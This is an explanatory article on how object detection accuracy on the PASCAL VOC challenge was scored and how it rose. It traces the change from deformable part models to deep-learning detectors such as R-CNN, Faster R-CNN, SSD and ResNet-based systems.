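# Object detection accuracy on PASCAL VOC, from deformable part models to deep learning

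## The challenge and how detection is scored

PASCAL VOC, the Visual Object Classes challenge, was a yearly computer vision competition held from 2005 to 2012. Entrants wrote programs to find familiar objects, such as cars, dogs and chairs, in ordinary photographs. Scores on its object detection task rose slowly until 2012, then jumped in 2013 and 2014 when researchers brought in deep learning, which uses layered networks that learn their own image features from labelled examples. The jump interests forecasters who want to know whether AI progress comes in sudden leaps. Its size depends on what the score measures and on whether the scores before and after it came from the same test.

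The organisers were Mark Everingham of the University of Leeds, Luc Van Gool of KU Leuven, Christopher Williams of the University of Edinburgh, John Winn of Microsoft Research and Andrew Zisserman of the University of Oxford. The European Union funded their work through a research network called PASCAL, short for pattern analysis, statistical modelling and computational learning. Each year the organisers released labelled photographs and scoring software, collected entries by a deadline, and held a workshop on the results.

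The first edition had four classes (bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people) and drew mostly on existing public image sets. The second had ten classes. Some of its images came from a Microsoft Research collection whose photographers had set out to capture particular objects, so the objects tend to be large, well lit and central. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage* lists both datasets as obsolete. In 2007 the organisers settled on the twenty classes they kept until the challenge ended: person; bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep; aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike and train; bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa and TV/monitor.

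From 2007 the photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe downloading 500,000 pictures by keyword, considering 44,269 and keeping 9,963. Annotators drew boxes around 24,640 objects in these pictures. They all worked at a single "annotation party" in Leeds so that everyone applied the same guidelines. The pictures were harder because nobody had taken them with object recognition in mind. In earlier image sets "person" had in practice meant "pedestrian", whereas the people in VOC 2007 ride horses and sit on buses.

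By 2012 the training data had grown to 11,540 images containing 31,561 objects, as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in the organisers' retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Nearly a third of those objects (10,129) were people, and only 702 were cows. A separate test set of 10,991 images had roughly the same mix.

### Classification and detection

The two main tasks used the same photographs. In classification, a program had to predict whether a class was present anywhere in the image. In detection, it had to draw a box around every object of the class. Scores on the two tasks could differ widely. For boats in 2012, the best classification entry scored 85.3 out of 100, and the best detector scored 24.8. Everingham and colleagues suggest that a classifier can use open water as a clue that a boat is present, but the water is much less help in placing a box around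 the hull.

### From boxes to a score

For each class, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a confidence value. The scoring program pools the boxes from all the test images and evaluates them in order of decreasing confidence. Only the order matters, so the confidence values need not be probabilities. Using a ranking also meant that the organisers did not have to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed objects.

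Each box then has to pass an overlap test. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box $B_p$ shares with the true box $B_{gt}$, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

A detection counts as correct only if its IoU exceeds 0.5, which is stricter than requiring half of the predicted box to overlap the true one. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction $s$ of its width, its IoU is $(1-s)/(1+s)$, which falls to 0.5 when $s$ reaches one third. If it is shifted by a fifth of its width sideways and a fifth of its height downwards, the IoU is 0.64/1.36, or 0.47, and the detection fails. Everingham and colleagues still describe the threshold as deliberately low, because the true boxes are somewhat subjective, for instance around a person with arms and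 legs spread.

Each true object can be matched only once. If a detector puts five boxes on one car, the program counts one correct detection and four errors, so the detector has to remove its own duplicates. The organisers flagged some objects as "difficult", for example because they were tiny or recognisable only from their surroundings, and neither missing nor finding one of these affects the score. Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, count 27,450 non-difficult objects in the training data. The retrospective's figure of 31,561 is probably higher because it includes difficult objects.

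At any point in the ranked list, precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects found so far. Take a toy test set with three dogs, A, B and C, and a detector that returns five boxes:

| Rank | Confidence | Best overlap | Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | dog A, IoU 0.80 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | dog A, IoU 0.70 | error (duplicate) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
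| 3 | 0.75 | dog B, IoU 0.62 | correct | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | dog C, IoU 0.45 | error (poor overlap) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | dog C, IoU 0.55 | correct | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 |

Precision zigzags as the list goes on. To smooth it, the program replaces the precision at each recall level $r$ with the best precision at that level or any higher one:

$$p_{\text{interp}}(r) = \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')$$

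Here that gives 1.00 for recall up to one third, 0.67 from there to two thirds, and 0.60 for the rest. Average precision (AP) is the area under this staircase. Each step is one third wide, so

$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60) = 0.756$$

or 75.6%. Had the detector suppressed its duplicate box on dog A, the three steps would have stood at 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, and AP would have been 91.7%. A confident mistake is expensive because it lowers the precision of everything below it. Caution has a price too: a detector that returned only the first box would make no errors at all and score 33.3%, since two of the three dogs would be missing.

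Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of AP over the twenty classes, so cows count as much as people despite being far rarer. A one-point gain in mAP can come from one point on every class or twenty points on a single class. The classes differ greatly in difficulty. In 2012 the best AP was 65.0 for aeroplanes and 19.5 for chairs.

Part of any difference in score between two detectors is due to chance in the choice of test images. Everingham and colleagues estimated how much by drawing images from the test set at random, with replacement, and rescoring the entries many times. For horses in 2012, the top entry had an AP of about 51, with a 95% range from 47.7 to 54.3, and they could not rule out first place for two other entries. Averaging over the twenty classes reduces this noise. If errors were independent between classes, a range of about three points either side would shrink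 to around 0.7. This figure is only rough, since the classes share images and their errors are not quite independent, but it is small enough that a ten-point lead in mAP is not luck, though a half-point lead may well be.

### Which scores can be compared

"Percent mAP on PASCAL VOC" is not a single scale, because the test changed from year to year.

| Year | Training images | Test images | AP computed from | Test labels |
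|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,011 | new | 11 recall levels | public |
| 2008 | 4,332 | new | 11 recall levels | withheld |
| 2009 | 7,054 | 2008 set plus new images | 11 recall levels | withheld |
| 2010 | 10,103 | 2009 set plus new images | all points | withheld |
| 2011 | 11,540 | 2010 set plus new images | all points | withheld |
| 2012 | 11,540 | same as 2011 | all points | withheld |

Up to 2008 the organisers collected new photographs every year, and the sets differ in ways unrelated to detectors. The 2007 set, for example, contains an unusual number of Christmas trees because the organisers collected it in January and Flickr returned recent pictures first. For 2008 they added random dates to their searches.

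The number of objects in the test set also affects precision. If a detector makes 50 correct boxes and 50 false ones at some confidence level, then on a test set with twice as many objects in the same number of images, it would make about 100 correct boxes and still 50 false ones. Its precision would rise from 50% to 67% without any change to the detector. People are so common in the photographs that their AP makes detectors look better at finding them than they are. When Everingham and colleagues corrected the 2012 detection results for the number of objects in each class, people fell from tenth place to third from last.

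From 2009, the organisers kept the previous years' images and added new ones. Every later test set therefore includes the VOC 2009 test images, and anyone with the submitted results can compare 2009 and 2012 entries on the same images. However, the 2012 entrants had 11,540 training images, compared with 7,054 in 2009, so some of the improvement over those years may come from more training data rather than better methods.

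The formula for AP changed in 2010. Until then, AP was the mean of the smoothed precision at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). For the three dogs, four of those levels fall on the first step, three on the second and four on the third, which gives (4 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.67 + 4 × 0.60)/11, or 76.4%. The later formula gives 75.6% for the same boxes. The difference is small here but can be large for weak detectors. Suppose a class has 200 objects, and a detector gets its most confident box right but finds no other objects. Precision at recall 0 is 1, so the old formula gives 1/11, or 9.1%, while the new one gives 0.5%. The organisers made the change because the old formula was too crude to separate weak detectors. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) sets out the same overlap threshold and the same rule on duplicates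 as the 2012 kit.

Access to the test labels also differs between years. In 2005 the organisers released the labels during the challenge, and some entrants tried many settings on the test set and reported the best one. Everingham and colleagues call the resulting figures "optimistic". From then on the organisers held the labels back until each challenge ended, and after 2007 they stopped publishing them. Researchers who want a score on a later test set must send their predicted boxes to a server, which the organisers kept open after the last challenge. The server limits the number of submissions and requires an institutional email address to stop people registering more than once.

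VOC 2007 is the most recent VOC test set that researchers can score themselves. This makes it convenient, and the PASCAL VOC organizers recommend it for comparing design choices. It is also the easiest to overfit, because only good practice prevents teams from tuning on the test images. A high score on VOC 2007 is more convincing when the same detector also does well on a test set scored only through the evaluation server.

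VOC had two detection competitions. In competition 3, entrants could train only on the images and labels that VOC supplied. In competition 4, they could use any other data except the test images, though the organisers barred Flickr pictures unless they had checked them for overlap with the test set. Competition 4 attracted no detection entries in 2007 or 2012. The organisers regretted a similar gap in the 2007 classification contest because it left open how well the methods of the day would do with unlimited training data. That question matters for R-CNN, the detector behind the later jump in accuracy. The web listing *Detection datasets results* puts R-CNN's score of 58.5% on VOC 2007 under competition 4 because its network was first trained on outside images. The extra training data is relevant to why the score rose, but the score is still comparable with earlier ones because the test images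 are the same.

Scores can be safely compared only when they come from the same test set, such as VOC 2007. To measure progress between 2009 and 2012, Everingham and colleagues rescored every entry on the VOC 2009 test images instead of using the scores from each year's contest.

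## Deformable part models and the slow gains of 2008–2012

Many entries from 2008 to 2012 built on the deformable part model (DPM), which Everingham and colleagues call the reference method for detection in those years. A DPM combines a coarse template of the whole object with finer templates of its parts, which can shift to fit the object's pose.

The deformable part model built on a detector by Dalal and Triggs that won the 2006 detection challenge with a single rigid template. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan (2008), in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, added movable parts and doubled the best 2006 score for detecting people. Teams led by Felzenszwalb jointly won the challenge in 2008 and 2009. They released their code so other groups could build on it.

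### How a DPM finds an object

A DPM represents an image by its edges rather than its raw pixel values, using the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). At each pixel, the program measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction. It then divides the image into cells of eight by eight pixels and adds up the edge strength in each cell, separately for nine directions. Finally, it divides these nine totals by the edge strength in each of four groups of neighbouring cells, which gives 36 numbers per cell. This division gives a car in shade and a car in sunlight similar numbers.

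Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues found in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that 11 combinations of the numbers HOG uses to describe each image cell carry essentially all the information. Their version of HOG uses 31 numbers per cell, including some that record which side of an edge is brighter. The detector learns its templates through training but matches them against these hand-designed HOG features.

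Objects appear at many sizes but each template has a fixed size, so the program shrinks the image in small steps and computes HOG at every step. It slides the whole-object template, called the root filter, over each resulting map and matches the part filters on a map with twice the resolution. For a face, the root filter might capture the outline while the part filters capture the eyes, nose and mouth.

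Each filter is a grid of weights. Its response at a position is the sum of the HOG numbers there, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. If $p_0$ is the position of the root and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the positions of the parts, the score of the whole arrangement is

$$\text{score}(p_0, \dots, p_n) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} F_i \cdot \phi(H, p_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i, dy_i, dx_i^2, dy_i^2) + b$$

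Here $F_i$ is a filter, $\phi(H, p_i)$ is the patch of HOG features under it, and $dx_i$ and $dy_i$ are the distances of part $i$ from its expected place. The four numbers in $d_i$ set the penalty for moving that part, and $b$ is a constant that makes the scores of different models comparable. At the start of training, $d_i$ is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), so moving a part two cells sideways and one cell down subtracts 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 from the score. The move improves the total score only if it raises the filter's response by more than 0.5. Training later adjusts the penalty for each part.

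The score of a root position is the best score over all placements of the parts. Once the root is in place, the best position for one part does not depend on the others, so the program can search for each separately. With six parts and 100 possible positions for each, it checks 600 placements instead of a trillion combinations.

A model of a bicycle's side view cannot match a front view by moving its parts, so Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained two complete models per class. They split the training examples by width-to-height ratio and, at each location, kept whichever model scored higher.

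Three more steps produce the final list of boxes. The program predicts the edges of each box from the positions of the root and the parts. It discards a box if a higher-scoring one covers at least half of it. Then a second classifier uses context to rescore the remaining boxes. It receives each box's original score, its coordinates and the highest score that each of the twenty classes reached in the same image, so a confident boat detection can lower the score of a sofa. The class scores that Felzenszwalb and colleagues give for VOC 2007 average to an mAP of 26.3% for the basic system, 26.8% with box prediction and 29.1% with context.

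### Training without labelled parts

The VOC annotators drew boxes around whole objects, so nobody had told the program where a horse's head or a car's wheel was. Felzenszwalb and colleagues treated the part positions as hidden variables and called their method a latent SVM, after the support vector machine, a standard classifier. It scores an example $x$ by its best hidden arrangement $z$:

$$f_\beta(x) = \max_{z} \beta \cdot \Phi(x, z)$$

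The vector $\beta$ holds all the filters, movement prices and constants, and $\Phi(x,z)$ holds the corresponding measurements from the image. Training looks for the $\beta$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f_\beta(x_i))$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an object and −1 for background. An object costs nothing if it scores at least 1, and neither does a background window that scores −1 or less. The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets the balance between the two.

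Training alternates between finding the best-scoring arrangement in each object example with the weights fixed and improving the weights with those arrangements fixed. The weight step is a convex problem, so it has no inferior local solutions. The alternation as a whole does have them, so the starting templates matter. Felzenszwalb and colleagues first trained root filters alone, then placed six parts over the regions where the root filter had the strongest positive weights. They also let the root shift slightly from the annotated box, which compensates for careless annotation.

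A single photograph can contain about 100,000 background windows, most of which are easy to reject and add little to training. The program therefore trains on a small set first. It then searches the images for windows that the current model gets wrong or only narrowly right, adds these "hard negatives", drops the easy ones and trains again. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that, if the arrangements in the object examples are held fixed, this procedure eventually reaches the same weights as training on every window. In practice, they stopped after a set number of rounds.

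### How much the movable parts contribute

On the 2006 images, adding parts to a single root filter raised AP for people from 24% to 38%. For cars the gain was smaller, from 48% to 55%, and adding a second root filter instead of parts raised AP more, to 58%. Movable parts and multiple models both help handle variation in how a class looks, so each can partly substitute for the other.

Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012), in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, tested how much the parts contribute to accuracy on VOC 2007. They started with a later DPM that had six models per class (three and their mirror images), with training examples grouped by box shape. They then built a second version that sorted the examples into fifteen groups by visual similarity. In both versions, they tried replacing the movable parts with a rigid template at the parts' finer resolution,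 which removed the movement but kept the detail.

| Groups of training examples | Movable parts | Rigid template |
|---|---|---|
| Six, by box shape | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| Fifteen, by appearance | 34.6% | 30.9% |

Divvala and colleagues suggest that the number of groups may matter more than the parts, the reverse of what most researchers believed. Their results support a weaker claim, because letting the parts move helps slightly more than better grouping does. Movement adds 5.0 points of mAP with six groups and 3.7 with fifteen, while better grouping adds 2.3 points with movable parts and 3.6 without. This comparison leaves out any gain from using six groups instead of one. The quality of the groups also matters, since adding more groups while still sorting by box shape lowered mAP by 1.2 points.

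### Did progress stall?

In the 2013 paper that introduced R-CNN, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues write that detection performance had "plateaued". Everingham and colleagues, reviewing the same period, list a "steady increase in performance" among the challenge's successes. The better description depends on whether one follows the DPM or the best system of the day.

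The DPM did level off. On VOC 2007 it went from 29.1% in the 2010 paper to 32.3% in the version that Divvala and colleagues tested and 33.7% in release 5, the code that Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester published as *voc dpm*. Release 5 scored almost the same on VOC 2010, where other systems had moved ahead:

| Detector | mAP on VOC 2010 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DPM release 5 | 33.4% | HOG, movable parts, context |
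| UVA | 35.1% | region proposals, colour and edge features |
| Regionlets | 39.7% | region proposals |
| SegDPM | 40.4% | DPM, image segmentation, context, image classification |

UVA, from the University of Amsterdam, divides the image into segments in several ways, merges them into candidate boxes, known as region proposals, and classifies only those boxes rather than sliding templates over the image. With fewer boxes to examine, it can spend more time describing each one, using about 360,000 numbers. In the class scores that Girshick and colleagues report, UVA led the DPM by 19 points on both cats and dogs but trailed it by 15 on people and 14 on bottles.

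This helps explain why combining methods worked so well. SegDPM combined DPM detectors with the output of a segmentation system, which assigns pixels to classes. It scored 7 points higher than release 5 on average, with cats and dogs accounting for a third of the total gain. It did no better than release 5 on people, bicycles, buses or bottles.

The yearly contests show the same pattern of additions. In 2008 the entry from Felzenszwalb's team averaged 22.9% over the twenty classes, barely ahead of a rival at 22.6%. The 2010 winner, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extended the DPM with local binary patterns, which describe texture, and more context. That year a team from MIT and UCLA gave the parts their own sub-parts. In 2011 and 2012 an Oxford group used a DPM to propose 100 candidates and rescored them with extra features and context. Its 2012 entry averaged 39.1%, just behind the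 winner, Amsterdam's UVA_HYBRID, at 40.9%. The rise from 22.9% to 40.9% may overstate or understate the progress by an unknown amount, because the test images, the training data and the formula for AP all changed in between.

The organisers rescored entries on the VOC 2009 images, which removes two of those three problems and leaves only the growth in training data. The best mAP rose gradually from 2009 to 2012, and so did the best AP for most classes, though less consistently than in classification. The gap between the best and worst entries also widened.

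The types of error changed too. Everingham and colleagues compared the top three detectors of 2009 with the top three of 2012, examining each detector's most confident boxes, up to the number of true objects. The later detectors generally confused classes less often, but more of their boxes fell on background or on unlabelled objects. Small objects remained very hard to detect. On a version of AP that corrects for how common a class is, all six detectors scored 0.00 on the smallest tenth of birds and of chairs. Slightly larger objects saw some improvement. For the next-smallest fifth of birds, the best score rose from 0.02 in 2009 to 0.18 in 2012.

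Accuracy was still improving, but slowly and with increasingly complex systems. By 2013 the best systems scored about 7 points higher than a well-tuned DPM.

### What held the scores back

From 2008 to 2011, the training sets grew every year while the methods also changed, so the contest results could not show which caused the gains. To separate the two effects, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues collected about ten times as many examples as VOC supplied for eleven of its classes (*Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, 2012). They trained rigid HOG templates on this data, varying the amount of data and the number of templates per class.

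More data sometimes made the templates worse. One cause was that most researchers left the setting $C$ fixed, even though its best value depends on the number of examples. Another was training a single template on examples that varied too much. On a training set containing faces from all angles, a template trained on the whole set made 900 errors, while one trained only on frontal faces made 470. With both problems under control, extra data helped, but the gains faded at around ten templates per class and 100 examples per template. Zhu and colleagues concluded that simply enlarging the training sets had little benefit.

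They also used face detection to test whether HOG itself had reached its limit. Their best set of rigid templates scored 76%, a DPM scored 80%, and a DPM with shared parts and more detailed training labels scored 91%, all on HOG features. Their explanation is that a DPM behaves like a collection of rigid templates, one for every arrangement of its parts, or roughly $10^{20}$ in their models. Because the arrangements share part filters, the detector can handle poses that never occurred in training.

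This result shows that HOG could support better detectors than rigid templates, at least for faces. It is much weaker evidence for cats and sofas, whose shapes vary more, and some of the gain to 91% may come from the extra labels.

Girshick and colleagues attributed the slow gains to the features. They argued that HOG and SIFT, a similar hand-designed description, correspond roughly to the first stage of visual processing in the brain, whereas recognition happens several stages later. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many points better features would add. The DPM was not limited to HOG by design, and Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) later recast it in a form that could use learned features in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*.

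The contest may also have slowed the search for alternatives. Everingham and colleagues acknowledge that a good strategy for entrants was to improve slightly on the previous year's winner, and that promising ideas could be dropped because they did not yet beat mature methods. The organisers offered prizes for novelty, but found it hard to judge and tended to favour entries that also scored close to the top.

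In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, the journal version of their study, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues expected the greatest gains to come from better representations and from learning algorithms that use large datasets efficiently. They found that extra data soon stopped helping templates built on fixed HOG features, but this left open how much a model that learned its own features could gain from far more images.

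## R-CNN and the detectors that followed

The first sign that learned features could benefit from far more images came from classification. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of deep learning system, on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. It won that year's ImageNet classification contest by a wide margin. Girshick and colleagues report that researchers at the contest's workshop argued vigorously over how far this success would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC.

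There were two good reasons to doubt that an image classification network would work for detection. It did not output bounding boxes, and it had nearly 60 million weights, while VOC 2007 had only 5,011 training images. R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", dealt with the first problem by using region proposals, a technique from older detectors, and with the second by pretraining the network on ImageNet.

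### How R-CNN finds an object

R-CNN first runs selective search, the method UVA used to propose regions, to get about 2,000 boxes per image. In VOC photographs, about 98% of the true objects overlap at least one of these boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or more, so the detector loses few objects at this stage.

The CNN accepts only 227 × 227 pixel images, so R-CNN stretches or squeezes each proposal to that size, which makes a tall bottle look squat. The warped image includes a 16-pixel margin of the proposal's surroundings. In pilot experiments, warping with this margin beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP.

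Each warped picture passes through five convolutional layers, which slide learned filters over the output of the layer before, and then through two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers produce 4,096 numbers per proposal, about a hundredth of what UVA used. For each class, a linear classifier scores the proposal by taking a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights. The program then removes duplicate detections within each class, much as a DPM does. Computing the proposals and features takes 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor.

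Many of the surviving boxes are slightly misplaced, and a last step called box regression corrects them. If a proposal $P$ has its centre at $P_x$ and has width $P_w$, the corrected box has

$$\hat{G}_x = P_x + P_w\, d_x(P), \qquad \hat{G}_w = P_w \exp(d_w(P))$$

where $d_x$ and $d_w$ are linear functions of the CNN's features, learned separately for each class. The vertical position and height work the same way. Suppose a proposal is 100 pixels wide and the right size, but sits 40 pixels to the left of the object. Its IoU is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, and it fails the overlap test. If $d_x$ comes out at 0.3, the box moves 30 pixels to the right, its IoU rises to 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and it passes.

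### Training the network

Girshick and colleagues first pre-trained the CNN to classify ImageNet photographs, using labels that name an object but do not say where it is. They then replaced the network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs with 21, one for each VOC class and one for background, and fine-tuned the network on warped proposals from VOC. During fine-tuning, any proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 counted as an example of the object it overlapped, which gave them about 30 times as many positive examples as the true boxes alone.

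For the linear classifiers they used stricter definitions. Only the true boxes were positive examples, and proposals with an IoU below 0.3 were negative ones. Raising this threshold to 0.5 reduced mAP by 5 points, and lowering it to 0 reduced mAP by 4. Replacing the separate classifiers with the fine-tuned network's outputs reduced mAP on VOC 2007 from 54.2% to 50.9%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had counted loosely placed boxes as positive examples. Another is that it drew its background examples at random, while the linear classifiers trained on hard negatives, as in a DPM.

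### The gain on VOC 2007, step by step

Girshick and colleagues measured R-CNN with and without its main components:

| Detector | mAP on VOC 2007 | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| DPM release 5 | 33.7% | – |
| R-CNN, pre-trained only (last feature layer) | 44.7% | 11.0 |
| + fine-tuning on VOC | 54.2% | 9.5 |
| + box regression | 58.5% | 4.3 |
| + deeper network (16 layers) | 66.0% | 7.5 |

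The 11.0 points in the second row include the effects of replacing the DPM's search and classifier as well as the effect of CNN features. The split between pre-training and fine-tuning depends on which layer supplies the features. Without fine-tuning, the first fully connected layer reaches 46.2%, which is better than the last. Fine-tuning adds 8.0 points when measured from that figure.

The convolutional layers held most of what the network carried over from ImageNet. With both fully connected layers removed, only 6% of the weights remained, yet mAP without fine-tuning was still 44.2%. Fine-tuning raised this reduced network to only 47.3%. Girshick and colleagues infer that the convolutional layers learn general features from ImageNet, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the later layers to combine them for the VOC classes. Some of these features are recognisable, but others are odd, such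 as a unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

A larger share of R-CNN's errors than of the DPM's came from badly placed boxes, and a smaller share came from mistaking background or other classes for the object, which is why Girshick and colleagues added box regression. The full detector, with box regression but not yet the deeper network, outperformed the DPM on both easy and hard cases. AP corrected for class frequency rose from 0.06 with the DPM to 0.39 with R-CNN for the object sizes each detector handled worst, and from 0.49 to 0.79 for the sizes each handled best.

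These gains came in stages. The first version of the R-CNN paper appeared online on 11 November 2013 and gave 48% on VOC 2007. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Generic Object Detection with Dense Neural Patterns and Regionlets*, list the same score, along with 43.5% for R-CNN on VOC 2010. The best earlier detectors in their comparison and in the published R-CNN paper had reached 41.7% on VOC 2007 and 40.4% on VOC 2010, so R-CNN initially led by 6.3 and 3.1 points.

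The version of 15 April 2014 raised the VOC 2007 score to 58.5%. Girshick and colleagues credit three changes: a higher learning rate at the start of fine-tuning, the padded warp and box regression. Box regression accounts for 4.3 of the 10.5 points. Most of the rest may come from the padding, because the cut-down network improved from 40.1% to 44.2% between versions even without fine-tuning, and the other two changes do not affect that score. The 66.0% result followed on 22 October 2014. It used a network that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman had developed for that year's ImageNet contest, which took about seven times as long to run as the earlier network.

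### Separating the features from the rest of the detector

UVA is the closest comparison to R-CNN because both classify proposals from selective search. On VOC 2010, UVA scored 35.1%, while R-CNN scored 50.2% before box regression and 53.7% after it. Neither the proposals nor the classifier can explain the 15-point gap before box regression, since the proposals came from the same method and R-CNN's classifier was the simpler of the two. Regionlets, which also combines selective search with hand-designed features, reached 39.7%, which reduces the CNN's advantage before box regression to 10.5 points.

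In a second experiment, *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick and colleagues kept the DPM but replaced its HOG features with the output of the CNN's fifth convolutional layer, without fine-tuning. This raised the DPM's score on VOC 2007 from 33.7% to 45.2%, slightly better than the 44.2% of R-CNN with comparable features. A sliding-window detector could therefore match R-CNN at this stage, without region proposals or warping. R-CNN was better on aeroplanes and cats, where segmentation tends to work, while the DPM was better on bottles, chairs and people.

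The best CNN version of the DPM had no movable parts. It replaced each feature value with the highest value in the surrounding 3 × 3 cells, which made it tolerant of small shifts. Removing the parts from the HOG version lowered its mAP to 25.2%. Adding eight parts to the plain CNN version raised mAP only from 43.3% to 44.4%. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the fifth layer's filters already act as a shared set of parts.

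Some of the DPM's 11.5-point improvement may have come from a change in training rather than from the features. The CNN version also used badly placed boxes on true objects as negative examples, while the standard HOG version took its negatives only from images without the object. With the standard practice, the CNN version's accuracy fell to 38.8%, so the training change may account for up to 6.3 of the 11.5 points.

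Zou and colleagues got a similarly modest improvement when they used CNN features in Regionlets. On VOC 2007, HOG alone gave 35.1% and fifth-layer CNN features alone gave 40.2%. Three hand-designed features together gave 41.7%, and adding the CNN features raised this to 46.1%. They did not fine-tune the network, so their CNN features, like those in the DPM experiment, were learned entirely from ImageNet. Such features were clearly better than HOG, but R-CNN needed fine-tuning to gain a large lead.

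Some early CNN detectors scored below the DPM. *Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, by Szegedy, Toshev and Erhan, adapted Krizhevsky's network to predict where objects were. For each class, one network produced a coarse 24 × 24 map of the area covered by objects, and four more mapped their top, bottom, left and right halves. A search then found the boxes that best fitted the maps, and a second pass on enlarged crops refined them. The detector's class scores on VOC 2007 average 30.5%, below the DPM's average. It did better than the DPM on birds, cats and dogs but scored 3.7% on bottles, against 25.3% for the DPM. A simpler CNN that classified about 150,000 windows per image averaged about 15%.

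Szegedy and colleagues trained their detector on about 11,000 VOC 2012 images. It scored 28 points below R-CNN's 58.5%, but the two detectors differed both in how they located objects and in the data used to learn their features, so the gap cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

### How much did the outside labels matter?

R-CNN trained on 1.2 million labeled images from outside VOC, about a hundred times as many as VOC 2012 supplied for training. No detection entry in the 2012 contest had used outside data, so part of R-CNN's lead over those entries came from the extra data.

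Outside data would probably have helped the older methods less, since Zhu and colleagues' HOG templates soon stopped benefiting even from extra examples of the classes they were meant to detect. The outside-data scores in *Detection datasets results* include one detector from 2012, *Multi-Component Models for Object Detection*, which scored 29.0%, lower than the DPM. R-CNN added a way to turn labels for a different task into useful features. The ImageNet labels contained no boxes, and many of the photographs showed a single centred object, unlike the cluttered scenes in VOC.

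The evidence that pre-training was essential is strong but indirect. Girshick and colleagues did not report results for R-CNN trained on VOC alone, but they showed that linear classifiers using features learned only from ImageNet reached 44% to 46% on VOC 2007.

R-CNN's developers also checked whether its pre-training data, from ImageNet, included VOC test images, since both datasets took pictures from Flickr. They found 38 near-duplicates among the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007 (0.8%), and 1.5% for VOC 2012. This overlap is much too small to explain a lead of 20 points, even if R-CNN had gained on every duplicate.

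### From R-CNN to 89%

R-CNN ran its network about 2,000 times per image, mostly on overlapping patches. SPPnet, the detector in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014), ran the convolutional layers once over the whole image and then pooled the features inside each proposal into a fixed number of values. It scored 59.2% on VOC 2007, only 0.7 points more than R-CNN. The benefit of sharing the computation was mainly faster detection, which made deeper networks practical.

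*Fast R-CNN* kept the shared computation but replaced the separate classifiers and box regression with outputs of a single network, so most of the detector could be trained together. With the 16-layer network, it trained nine times faster than R-CNN, ran 213 times faster, and had a higher mAP on VOC 2012.

Selective search was now the slow step. In Faster R-CNN, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) replaced it with a small network that learns to propose boxes from the same features the detector uses for classification. The detector needed only 300 proposals per image and processed five images a second, including every step.

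YOLO and SSD, also from 2015, removed the separate proposal stage. They predict boxes and class scores at many fixed positions in a single pass through the network. SSD predicts from several layers with different resolutions, which helps it handle objects of different sizes. Codesota's *Pascal VOC 2012*, a collection of published results, lists two versions of SSD at 77.5% and 80.0%. It also lists two Faster R-CNN results, 70.4% and 75.9%, both using the same 16-layer network, so the 5.5-point difference between them most likely comes from extra training data.

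By the end of 2015, researchers were adding bounding boxes as well as labels from outside VOC to their training data. Many used COCO, a larger detection dataset whose 80 classes include all 20 of VOC's. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) combined this data with a residual network, or ResNet, whose shortcut connections between layers make very deep networks easier to train. After training on COCO and fine-tuning on VOC, the detector reached 85.6% on VOC 2007 and 83.8% on VOC 2012. The paper reports that the VOC 2012 result was ten points above the previous best, which implies a previous record of about 74%. Codesota lists higher figures for Faster R-CNN and SSD under the papers' release dates, but these may come from later revisions.

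The ResNet detector scored nearly 20 points higher on VOC 2007 than the 16-layer R-CNN. It was deeper, had a faster design and was also trained on COCO boxes, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed. Later work suggests that the boxes contributed a lot. Li, Singh and colleagues (2019) concluded in *An Analysis of Pre-Training on Object Detection* that pre-training on large detection datasets is crucial when the final dataset is small, as VOC is.

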